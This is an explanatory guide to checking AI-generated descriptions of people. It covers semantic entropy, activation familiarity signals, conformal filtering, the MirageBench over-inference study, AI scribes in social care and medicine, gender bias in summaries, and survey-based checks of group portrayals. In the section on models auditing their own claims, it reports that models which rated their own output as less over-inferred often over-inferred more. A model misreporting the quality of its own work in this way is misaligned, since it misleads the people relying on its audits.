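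> semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Suppose that ten answers about Brenneck's birthplace name Hamburg seven times, Bremen twice and Kiel once. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the three terms are

> 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 ≈ 0.80

The unit is the nat, which simply means that the formula uses natural logarithms. An entropy of 0.80 is what a model would have if it chose evenly among about 2.2 answers. Other splits of ten answers compare as follows:

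| Split of ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.80 |
| Five places, twice each | 1.61 |
| Ten different places | 2.30 |

No fixed score separates knowledge from guessing, so researchers mostly use the score to rank answers by how suspicious they are. If the model names Hamburg as Brenneck's birthplace in seven answers out of ten, that shows how the model distributes its answers. This distribution can be badly wrong, so it doesn't follow that there is a 70% chance Brenneck was born there.

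### The same wrong answer every time

A model that always makes the same guess has a semantic entropy of zero, as does a model that has learned the fact. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated consistent wrong answers in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They took science and general knowledge questions that a model had answered wrongly, sampled 15 more answers to each, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the first. They then used AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1.0 is perfect) to measure how well semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones.

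The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied between samples, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is roughly chance or worse. Asking the model whether its answer was true did somewhat better on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75. Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so asking again will miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors.

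The frequency of such errors depends on the model and the questions. In a pilot study for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model gave identical answers in all ten samples for about 12% of its hallucinations. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark, and 0.579 for a simpler consistency check. The paper promotes a rival method that combines 31 measurements and reaches 0.825, so its benchmark may not show the older methods at their best. Still, the gap between 0.6 and 0.9 is a reason not to quote a single accuracy figure for this kind of test.

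In accounts of people, the guesses a model is most likely to repeat are stereotypes. A model with no information about Ms Pell might give a different year for her discovery each time, but always answer "history" when asked what she studied. Asking again would then expose the discovery as a guess but make the degree look certain. Nobody has tested this on profiles of private people, but it follows from how the method works, since a strong stereotype makes one answer much more probable than the rest.

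Asking a different model helps catch errors that are peculiar to the first. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated the same wrong answer, so disagreement between two models is a useful warning sign. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than the 9.6% suggests, because those questions were about science and trivia. When models guess from a person's occupation, they may well share the stereotype, and three of the models that Monperrus tested credited him with the same nonexistent grant.

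Long accounts pose a further problem because the model continues from what it has already written. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied this in long answers from small Qwen models, checking their claims against the web. Unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim were nearly four times as numerous as those that started a run, yet their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower. In the largest of the four models in this comparison, which had 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was.

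Ms Pell's profile contains such a pair. Once the text mentions the discovery of the charter, a model might add "the proudest day of her career" almost every time. A reader should therefore take the first doubtful claim in a passage and test it in a conversation that doesn't include the profile. If that claim fails, the ones that depend on it fail too.

### Reading the activations

A developer, or anyone who runs a model on their own computer, can also look at the model's internal activity while it processes a name. Some internal features respond to familiar names. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tried a cruder measure that doesn't require finding particular features, using four Polish language models from the Bielik family with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters.

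The main experiment used 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones, and 42 invented ones. Each model received the question "Who is this? Answer in one sentence" with a name filled in. Brzezinka recorded the activity of the artificial neurons in each layer at the end of the question, before the model began to answer, and measured how concentrated that activity was.

A neuron's share of the activity is its squared activation divided by the total of all the squared activations. One of the two measures is the sum of the squares of these shares. It is 1 if one neuron has all the activity, and 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, if four neurons share it equally. The other measure applies the entropy formula from the birthplace example to the neurons' shares instead of the shares of answers.

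The better of the two measures separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. It needed only a single pass through the model and no sampled answers. It also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones (0.97 to 1.00), which suggests it was not just detecting unusual strings of letters in the invented names. It was much worse at separating obscure athletes from invented ones (0.70 to 0.82). The measure detects familiarity, so it can't reliably show whether an unfamiliar person exists.

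The models' answers hardly reflected this signal. Across 2,520 sampled answers, two thirds of them about obscure or nonexistent athletes, the models refused twice and hedged once. Bielik's training is a more likely explanation than the instruction to answer in one sentence, which didn't prevent Gemma 4 12B from refusing. Given the same questions, Gemma refused in all five samples for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the 42 obscure ones, and only 7 of the famous ones.

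Models also made factual errors about famous athletes. For each model, the table gives the number of athletes, out of 42, for whom all five answers were correct. The strict judge rejected any answer it found incorrect, including some that a length limit had cut off. The lenient judge accepted answers that left things out but rejected those that invented any significant achievement.

| Bielik model | Familiarity signal (AUROC) | All correct, strict | All correct, lenient |
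|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0 | 6 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 | 16 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 | 24 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 | 33 |

Even the smallest model responded differently to the footballer Robert Lewandowski than to an invented name, but small models tended to identify famous athletes correctly and then add titles the athletes had never won. Within the famous group, neither measure of concentration reliably distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy, with five answers per athlete, separated famous from invented names less well than the concentration measures did (0.71 to 0.83), but it scored up to 0.87 at separating correct answers from wrong ones across all the athletes. The two checks could be combined, using familiarity to decide whether the model should answer from memory and repeated questions to test what it then writes.

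The pattern is more secure than the exact figures. Each group had only 42 athletes, Claude models did all the judging, and the chosen way of trimming extreme activations was the most favourable of four that Brzezinka tried on the smallest model. The familiarity signal also appeared with the other three settings, and for cities, writers and musicians. People who use a commercial chatbot through its website can't check for this signal, because they can't see the model's activations.

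### Dropping the doubtful claims

With a measure of confidence in each claim, a system can leave out the doubtful ones. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this as they write. The models reason in steps before answering, and the researchers used VeriScore, the automatic checker from the previous section, to check each step's claims against search results. They labelled a step "reliable" if a large enough share of its claims were supported, and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrote the answers to rely only on the reliable steps. After training on such examples, a model needs no search. It labels its own steps and bases its answer on those it marked reliable.

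The table gives F1 scores for biographies, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Original | Trained to decline when unsure | Trained to label its steps | Original, with search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 39.9 | 21.9 | 49.7 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.5 | 32.2 | 54.7 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2 | 33.9 | 61.1 | 81.3 |

The labels raised the score by 10 to 13 points, but answers became 56% to 63% shorter for the three Qwen models that Luo and colleagues timed. Declining scored poorly partly because a response with no supported claims scores zero, even when declining was sensible. VeriScore also produced both the training labels and the final scores, which may make the method look better than it is. Giving the original models search results raised their scores by 33 to 45 points (last column), far more than training them to be selective about what they recalled.

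Luo and colleagues' method improves answers on average but guarantees nothing about the next answer. Conformal filtering, which Mohri and Hashimoto applied to language models in 2024, does provide a guarantee. It requires a set of biographies whose claims someone has already checked. A model rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 1, and the filter deletes claims rated below a cutoff.

Suppose there are 99 checked biographies, and errors are allowed in at most 10% of filtered biographies. The cutoff rises, deleting more claims, until at most 9 of the 99 still contain an error. The limit is 9 because the calculation counts the next, unseen biography as a failure, and (9 + 1)/(99 + 1) is exactly 10%. This works even if the confidence ratings are inaccurate, but poor ratings lead to a higher cutoff, so the filter deletes more true claims along with the false ones.

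Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, object that deleting sentences can leave a text incomplete or incoherent. Their method instead chooses among whole drafts. It multiplies the confidence ratings of all the claims in a draft, rejects drafts whose product falls below a threshold, and always keeps "I don't know" as a possible response. This makes long drafts more likely to be rejected. Ten claims rated 0.98 each have a product of 0.82, while thirty have a product of 0.55.

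They compared the two approaches on 682 people from the biography test by Min and colleagues, with 20 drafts per person from a Llama model. Both met their accuracy targets. As the targets became stricter, claim-by-claim filtering cut more from every biography. Choosing among drafts produced fuller biographies but declined more often. A judge model rated a heavily cut biography above a refusal, so choosing among drafts scored lower once refusals were counted. When the model had little information about a person, none of the drafts was good enough to choose, and declining was the only safe response.

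The guarantee holds only on average, for people like those in the checked set. The people in this test had Wikipedia pages, so a cutoff that works for them may not work for someone without one, such as a municipal archivist. Even where the guarantee holds, some individual biographies can be wrong, and the reader can't tell which.

A reader can do a rough version of this filtering by hand. The reader can request the account ten times in separate conversations, keep the details that appear in nearly all of them, and cross out any that would fit most people in the same job. For Ms Pell, that would probably leave very little beyond the three facts the user supplied.

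## Checking a description of a private person against the notes it came from

A reader who has the three facts about Ms Pell can check each claim in her profile against them, so they don't need ten versions of it. A reader with the original can check a summary of a conversation or a case file in the same way. This check shows whether a claim has support, but it can't establish whether the claim is true.

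### Three facts about a stranger

Sun and colleagues ran this check on a large scale with a benchmark called MirageBench. It contains 150 invented people, or personas, each with 15 attributes such as an occupation, a diet and a living situation. The models saw only three statements by each persona. One persona, Alex Chen, mentions working as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, going rock climbing at the weekend, and having a cat called Pixel that knocked over a coffee.

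Each model did six tasks for every persona, with instructions to be specific and personal. It wrote a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, planned a weekend in an unfamiliar city, chose a $100 birthday present, described the persona's home, and named the persona's likely main source of stress. A separate judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, then extracted every claim about the persona and gave it one of four labels.

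| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim | What the persona had revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates the evidence | Enjoys rock climbing | Went climbing and loved it |
| Reasonable | Goes one common-sense step further | Might be a night owl | Was still watching anime at 4am |
| Stereotype | Fills a gap with a picture of the group | Has a modern, functional apartment | Works as a software engineer |
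| Fabricated | Has no basis | Wants to meet someone with a passion for adventure | Went climbing and has a cat |

Stereotyped and fabricated claims together make up over-inference, which means attributing to a person something that the evidence about that person doesn't license:

> over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) / all claims

The 12 models produced 143,616 claims, or about 13 per response. Their over-inference rates ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B, averaging 41.6%. On average, 26% of a model's claims restated the evidence, 32% were reasonable inferences, 11% were stereotypes and 31% were fabrications. Sun and colleagues stress that about three quarters of the claims go beyond what the user communicated. That is correct, but those claims include the reasonable inferences, which most users would presumably accept.

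The length of the responses explains little of the difference between models. GPT-5.4-nano made the fewest claims (7,790) and Gemini 3 Flash the most (14,396), but their rates were similar, at 38% and 41%.

Stereotypes affected how much the models over-inferred. A third of the personas fitted common expectations, such as a female nurse who enjoys yoga, and a third defied them, such as a male kindergarten teacher who knits and lifts weights. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for the conventional personas and 37.0% for the unconventional ones, and it was higher for the conventional personas in all 12 models. Perhaps it is harder for a model to fill in missing details when the facts it has don't fit a familiar pattern.

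To test the judge, one person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels. The judge's exact label matched the person's for 90% of claims, and their labels matched on whether a claim was over-inferred for 95%. Chance alone would produce about 50% agreement on over-inference, so Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is (0.95 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.90. For the exact labels, kappa is 0.86.

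When the annotator and the judge disagreed, the annotator was more often the stricter of the two. The sample included 100 claims with each of the judge's labels. The annotator thought 14 of the claims the judge called reasonable had no support, and accepted 6 of those it called stereotypes. Correcting the average shares for these disagreements raises the over-inference rate from about 42% to 46%. But the corrections reflect one annotator's standard, and a second person might distinguish inferences from stereotypes differently.

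### Whether the tasks invited invention

Asking a chatbot to describe a home it has never seen means asking it to make something up. Similarly, a dating profile has to mention what its owner is looking for, and a letter of recommendation has to praise something. It seems unfair to count details invented for these tasks as errors, and the results by task give this objection some support.

| Task | Grounded | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference rate |
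|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the home | 15.0% | 19.8% | 38.0% | 57.8% |
| Letter of recommendation | 12.0% | 7.8% | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Main source of stress | 22.0% | 9.1% | 30.7% | 39.8% |
| Weekend plan | 26.0% | 10.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Dating profile | 34.0% | 4.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Birthday present | 40.0% | 8.8% | 18.3% | 27.0% |

Under its instructions, the judge could use the task to understand a response but not as evidence, so a claim that the user was planning a weekend trip counted as fabricated even when the user had asked for a weekend plan. Sun and colleagues accept that their fabrication rates are an upper bound for anyone who thinks the request itself supports some claims.

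Two of the prompts, about the home and about stress, asked outright what the model "thinks". Leaving out both lowers the overall rate only from 42% to about 37%, so requests for guesswork account for a small part of the result. The birthday present prompt is a better test of the objection because a model could answer it entirely from the persona's stated hobbies. More than a quarter of the claims in the answers still went beyond the evidence.

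The harm from a false claim also depends on who reads it. People know what their own homes look like, so a wrong description does them little harm. An employer who reads that Alex Chen "mentored junior colleagues" has no way to know that the notes given to the model mentioned only climbing and a cat. The letter of recommendation had the largest share of fabricated claims of any task, and it was the only one written for a stranger. Genre conventions can explain why a model invents an achievement, but they aren't evidence that the achievement is real.

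### Models auditing their own claims

After each task, Sun and colleagues showed the model its own response and the three facts, and asked it to apply the same four labels to its claims. The table shows half of the models.

| Model | Over-inference by its own audit | Over-inference by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.1% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.1% | 41.1% |
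| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 49.0% | 37.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | 43.1% |

Models that reported less over-inference tended to show more of it. Across all 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.60, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. This result is tentative because, with so few models, the plausible range runs from −0.90 to +0.06, which includes no relation. It also depends heavily on Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. Without them, the correlation is only −0.33. The most likely explanation is that the reported percentages mostly reflect how strictly each model labels its own claims.

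The audit was more useful for comparing responses from the same model. A high self-reported rate identified the worse responses with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.83, and above 0.75 for most models. A reader with fifty summaries from one tool could therefore use its audit to decide which to check first, but shouldn't choose between two tools by comparing their self-reported rates.

The audit is less reliable for finding individual claims, because the model and the judge divided the responses into claims differently. GPT-5.5 found an average of 34 claims in each of its responses, while the judge found 12.

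Models did much better when they listed their inferences before writing anything. Sun and colleagues gave them the three facts and asked for every reasonable inference, with a reason for each. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these items incorrect. "Incorrect" may be a looser standard than "unsupported", so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Still, a user could ask for such a list first, cross out anything doubtful, and have the model write from what remains. The study did not test remedies, so it is unknown how well this would work.

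### When the notes already contain guesses

Many assistants keep a memory of each user and consult it in later conversations. Because the model wrote both the memory and the profile, a reader who checks one against the other may find support for every claim and still learn little about whether the profile is accurate.

In a pilot with two personas, Sun and colleagues had models update such a memory over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's list of inferred attributes grew from about 18 to 125. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" on the list even after the user described visiting a big city for the first time. The prompt encouraged growth by telling models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, but this message did contradict the entry. The researchers did not see any model withdraw an inference because of a later contradiction.

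Users don't reliably correct these guesses either. Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, simulated 300 users who each had 80 sessions with an assistant. When the assistant had access to memory, 38% of its responses carried forward some personal detail from an earlier session, often as an unstated assumption. The simulated users mostly left such details unchallenged, as did eight human participants in a pilot. Session summaries then included some details the assistant had introduced, despite an instruction to record only what the user had said.

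Few of the details carried forward were wrong, and memory reduced the share of responses with baseless assumptions from 11% to 7%. But Kaneko and colleagues found that wrong details became entrenched when nobody corrected them, so a user's failure to correct a detail is weak evidence that it is right.

A stored memory can also lose the part of a fact that matters. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is "deathly allergic" to peanuts but whose stored record mentions only an allergy. The notes to check against are what the person originally said or wrote, because any later summary is another account that needs checking.

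### What writing reveals about personality

Notes seldom state a person's temperament, but the person's own words are some evidence of it. Researchers usually test this with the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A model scores a writer's traits from a text, and the researchers compare the scores with the writer's answers to a questionnaire. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reviews several such studies, whose results are very uneven.

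| What the model read | Correlation with people's own ratings |
|---|---|
| Chats in which the chatbot set out to assess the person | 0.44–0.45 |
| Counselling dialogues in Chinese | 0.3–0.5 |
| Essays and another standard collection of texts | 0.25–0.29 at best |
| 15-minute interviews | Mostly around zero or negative |

A correlation of 0.45 is respectable for psychology but weak evidence about any one person. If scores follow a bell curve, the chance of correctly placing someone above or below average on a trait is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation. That is 65% when r is 0.45 and about 59% when r is 0.27, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even the best of these results would justify writing "her messages suggest that she may be fairly outgoing", but not "she is outgoing".

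Models can agree with each other about a person without being accurate. In the interview study, scores from GPT-4 and a smaller version of it correlated at 0.50 or more with each other, but neither model's scores matched the 102 people being scored, except weakly on agreeableness. In a Czech study of 155 people, partners and outside raters were both more accurate than GPT-4, which often rated people high on a trait and rarely low.

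Di Cursi and colleagues found a similar bias when they used five models to detect whether a trait was present in essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. Longer prompts that described the trait in detail reduced unusable answers but made the models more likely to label the trait as present. Extraversion and neuroticism were the hardest to detect, and no combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable. The models were GPT-4 and four small ones, so current models may do better.

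These studies all gave the model something the person had written or said, often at length (the typical essay had about 700 words). Ms Pell's profile calls her quiet, roughly a judgment of low extraversion, without using anything she wrote or said. Case notes are hardly better evidence, because they are mostly in the social worker's words and their style may reflect the social worker more than the client.

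### Additions, omissions and changes of tone

The notes in MirageBench are three sentences long. Real records are longer, and a summary has to leave out most of what they contain, so it can mislead by omission as well as by adding things.

| Change | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | A case note mentions suicidal thoughts that nobody discussed | Look in the notes for the basis of each claim |
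| Alteration | A 145 mg tablet becomes 160 mg | Compare names, numbers and dates with the notes |
| Omission | Delirium and a chest infection become "health complications" | Look in the summary for each important line of the notes |
| Change of tone | "Unable to" becomes "requires assistance with" | Compare the wording with the notes, and with summaries of similar people |

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied tools that record a social worker's conversation and draft the official note. These tools have spread fast. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), which presents the findings, reports that one tool was in use in 85 local authorities in 2025. The researchers held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools.

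Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that one draft "indicated that there was suicidal ideation", though the client had never talked about it. A social worker caught that mistake before it reached the case file. But an interviewee described a child's file that contained wrong names or an irrelevant conversation about a cat because a colleague hadn't proofread it properly.

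Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, gave further examples in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the transcript of a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care. Some drafts focused on the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker needed a record of the parents' "really intense arguments" at home, which were distressing the child. One social worker called a tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewording its drafts.

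Some social workers skimmed each draft for two minutes, while others checked it line by line and saved no time. According to CELCIS, nobody reported errors left in their own records, but several worried about errors in their colleagues' records. The interviews show what kinds of error occur but not how often, because councils have mostly measured the time saved. There is also no good comparison with records written before the tools were introduced. Parker acknowledges that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as those of an overstretched social worker, or better.

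In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a tool that used both video and sound made errors on 46 of 2,160 data points (2%) from simulated medication histories, entering 36 incorrectly and omitting 10. If the errors are independent, about 35% of 20-item histories will contain at least one.

The errors also differed greatly in importance. Nine were wrong dates of birth, which a clinic would probably notice, but one turned a prawn allergy into no known allergies. Counting errors gives these equal weight, whereas the physicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. They rated 356 of the 7,545 notes the tool had helped write.

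Wrong entries outnumbered omissions in the medication study, but that tool could see the medicines and had a fixed list of items to fill in. For ordinary appointments, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* cites other studies in which omissions were the most common error. The doctors in its own study audited their own notes and found both omissions and hallucinations infrequent. Self-audits may undercount omissions, since a missing sentence is harder to notice than a false one.

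Fluent errors are harder to notice than garbled ones. Dutch cardiologists describe both kinds in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. Their tool turned the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun, which no doctor would sign. After a patient described an earlier cancer, it also added the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy", which reads like an ordinary part of a note. A review of such tools, *For the record*, found that reviewers often prefer AI-drafted notes and rate them highly for organisation and thoroughness, although some contain errors serious enough to change a patient's treatment.

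Checking a note against a transcript can't reveal a mistake in the transcript. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two tools on simulated appointments in which an interpreter made 20 errors. The tools carried 11 and 12 of them into the notes, including 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in interpreting the patient's words. A claim in such a note can fully match the interpreter's English even though the patient never said it.

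### The same notes for a man and a woman

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested whether a summary depends on the person's gender when nothing else differs. He took social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London and made a second version of each with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". He left out records that wouldn't make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

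Llama 3, from Meta, showed no significant gender difference in themes or word choice. Google's Gemma showed many.

| In Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Terms for physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Terms for mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The last row reflects a tendency to open women's summaries with a phrase such as "The text describes", while men's summaries began with their needs. In one pair, the man was described as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, while the woman was described as independent "despite her limitations". In another, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, where the woman's referred to "health complications". Councils allocate care according to need, so a reader with only these summaries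 might well give the man more help.

Invention explains very little of this. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a term had no basis in the original. He compares this with 1.6 million opportunities, but that figure counts every term in every summary, which makes the rate look tiny. The rate per summary is about one in 1,600, which is still low. However, the search covered only diagnoses, so it would have missed an invented event or remark.

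Most sentences in Gemma's summaries of women would therefore pass a check against the notes. The woman in the pair above may in fact have been able to maintain her personal care. A reader would notice the problem only by looking for what is missing or by comparing her summary with the man's. The models are small and date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current tools, but the difference between Llama 3 and Gemma is a reason to test each tool separately.

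### Marking the lines

Suppose a social worker makes these notes after visiting Mr Harrow, an invented client:

1. Aged 84, lives alone.
2. Two falls since March, the second needing a hospital stay.
3. Daughter visits on Sundays.
4. Says he manages his own washing and meals.
5. Out-of-date food in the fridge, one pan burnt through.
6. Takes warfarin, unsure whether he took it today.
7. Doesn't want carers "at the moment".

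A model turns them into this summary:

> Mr Harrow is 84, lives alone and manages his own washing and meals. He has had some recent health issues but has a close and supportive family. He does not want carers because he fears losing his independence.

The reader labels each claim with the number of the line in the notes that supports it, or with a zero if no line does. This takes longer than marking whole sentences, but all three sentences here mix supported and unsupported claims.

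| Claim | Line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He is 84 and lives alone. | 1 | Stated |
| He manages his own washing and meals. | 4 | Altered: he says so, and line 5 casts doubt on it |
| He has had some recent health issues. | 2 | Supported, but the falls and the hospital stay are gone |
| He has a close and supportive family. | 3 | Over-inferred from one daughter's visits |
| He does not want carers. | 7 | Supported, but "at the moment" is gone |
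| He fears losing his independence. | 0 | Stereotype of an old man who refuses help |

Then the reader checks in the other direction, looking for lines of the notes whose numbers are not in the table. Lines 5 and 6 are missing. Leaving out line 6 is probably the summary's most serious problem, because warfarin makes bleeding after a fall more dangerous and Mr Harrow may not be taking it correctly. Checking only the summary's sentences would not have revealed this omission.

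If time is short, it makes sense to start with the details where an error could do the most harm, such as medicines, allergies, risks of violence or self-harm, and statements about what the person wants. Words that attribute or limit a claim, such as "says", "at the moment" and "only if", are also worth checking, since a summary can drop them without seeming to change anything.

### Swapping one fact

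To test the tone and the choice of details, the reader changes one fact that shouldn't affect the summary and runs the tool again. Here "Mr Harrow" becomes "Mrs Harrow", and only the pronouns change with it. The fact should ideally have no bearing on the person's needs, which is why Rickman excluded records about sex-specific conditions.

A model can word the same notes differently each time, so the reader needs several summaries of each version. Ten of each would give a rough picture. The reader counts how many mention the falls, the burnt pan and the warfarin, and notes words such as "unable", "despite" and "independent". If the falls appear in nine of Mr Harrow's summaries and four of Mrs Harrow's, that is suspicious but not conclusive, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Small differences like Gemma's 5% gap in physical health terms show up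 only across hundreds of records, so an organisation that uses a tool every day is better placed to find them than a single reader.

The swap also works on a profile built from a few facts. Suppose we change Ms Pell's job to scaffolder but keep the facts that she has held her post since 2009 and cycles to work. The charter should disappear from the new profile, because scaffolders don't keep archives. But if the profile also changes her from quiet to outspoken, the model based her temperament on her job.

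## Checking claims about a group against survey data

A model that portrays Ms Pell as quiet because she is an archivist is relying on an assumption about archivists in general, which only a survey can test. Before comparing a model's account of a group with a survey, a reader has to turn its sentences into numbers.

### From a sentence to three numbers

Suppose a chatbot describes the voters of an invented district and writes, "Rural voters distrust banks." The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, asks how much confidence people have in those who run banks and offers three answers. Imagine that a local survey asked the same question and scored the answers from 1 to 3:

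| | Rural voters | Urban voters |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly any (1) | 45% | 30% |
| Only some (2) | 40% | 50% |
| A great deal (3) | 15% | 20% |
| Mean | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| Variance | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The rural mean is 0.45 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.15 × 3, or 1.70. The variance is the average squared distance of the answers from the mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.7 for both groups.

If the chatbot's sentence means that most rural voters have hardly any confidence in banks, it is false, since 55% have at least some. If it means that they have less confidence than urban voters, it is true, but the gap is only 0.20 points. If it suggests that rural voters think alike, it is inconsistent with the survey, where the standard deviation is more than three times the gap. When one rural and one urban voter are picked at random, the rural voter has less confidence about 40% of the time,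 the same amount 36% of the time and more 24% of the time. The survey supports the weaker claim that rural voters are somewhat more likely than urban voters to distrust banks.

Eta-squared, the share of variation that group membership explains, combines the gap and the spread in one figure. If the two groups are the same size, the overall mean is 1.80 and each group's mean is 0.10 away from it, so the variance between groups is 0.10², or 0.01. The variance within groups averages 0.50. Membership therefore explains 0.01 of the total variance of 0.51, or about 2%.

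The survey has to fit the claim. Confidence in the people who run banks is not quite the same as trust in banks, and a survey from before a banking crisis may mislead about the years after it. Another common problem is that too few people from the group answered. If only 20 rural voters had answered, their mean would typically be off by about 0.16 by chance, which is most of the gap.

### Predicting the average for everyone

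A description of a group can be close to the survey results without containing any information specific to that group. In the invented district, 37.5% of all voters have hardly any confidence in banks, 45% have some and 17.5% have a great deal. Suppose somebody predicts this split for both rural and urban voters.

Researchers often measure the error of such a prediction as an earth mover's distance, which reflects how many answers would have to move, and how far, to turn one split into the other. For ordered answers, the calculation uses running totals. For rural voters, the predicted share for "hardly any" is 7.5 points too low, and the share for "hardly any" and "only some" together is 2.5 points too low. These errors add up to 10 points, and dividing by two, the number of steps on the scale, gives an error of 5%. The prediction is therefore 95% accurate for rural voters, and the same calculation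 gives 95% for urban voters, even though the prediction gives both groups the same split. A model whose descriptions were 90% accurate would be less accurate than this prediction, although 90% sounds impressive.

Any check of a group description needs a baseline that predicts the overall average for every group, and most models fail to beat it. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) compared models with the World Values Survey on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided respondents from five countries into as many as 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Terra and several smaller ones, answered as members of each group. The baseline was 85% to 92% accurate, depending on the question. It matched or beat the models' accuracy in 157 of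 164 runs, where a run is one version of a model answering one question by one method.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the baseline uses the survey's real average and the models had to estimate it. But a reader checking an account against a survey also has that average.

The baseline is a hurdle, not a good description. da Silva and colleagues therefore also measure whether the groups differ by the right amount and whether the right groups differ. They illustrate this with three groups whose average attitudes are 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Three imaginary models reproduce the attitudes of the whole population perfectly and are equally accurate on average about the groups:

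| Model's mistake | Accuracy | Size of differences (survey = 1) | Match in which groups differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every group the same answers | 0.93 | 0 | None |
| Puts the groups too far apart | 0.93 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Swaps the second and third groups | 0.93 | 1.00 | −0.50 |

The last column is a rank correlation, which is high if the pairs of groups furthest apart in the survey are also furthest apart in the model's answers. Among the real models, the median was only 0.06. Of 52 runs with current models that had no extra training, 43 understated the differences between groups and nine overstated them. Only one of those nine had a correlation above 0.1, so when these models did distinguish groups strongly, the largest differences were mostly between the wrong groups.

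Some of this shortfall comes from the survey. With 26,981 respondents in 687 groups, the average group had about 39 members, so some of the measured differences between groups are due to chance and no model could reproduce them. Extra training on survey answers didn't help much. After training on Mexican data, the models' answers moved closer to the Mexican average, but their combined score for representing groups within Mexico fell slightly.

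### Too different or too alike

Published comparisons seem to disagree about whether models exaggerate group differences or erase them. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had two Claude and two Llama models answer survey questions as people with stated traits. One question, from the General Social Survey, was whether it is better for everyone if the man earns the money and the woman looks after the home. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' answers, compared with 60% to 69% in the models' answers.

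The result was more extreme for confidence in banks, where political views explain about 1.5% of the variation among real people but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's answers. Across seven political categories, the share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24%. Anyone who relied on the simulated survey would greatly overstate the political divide.

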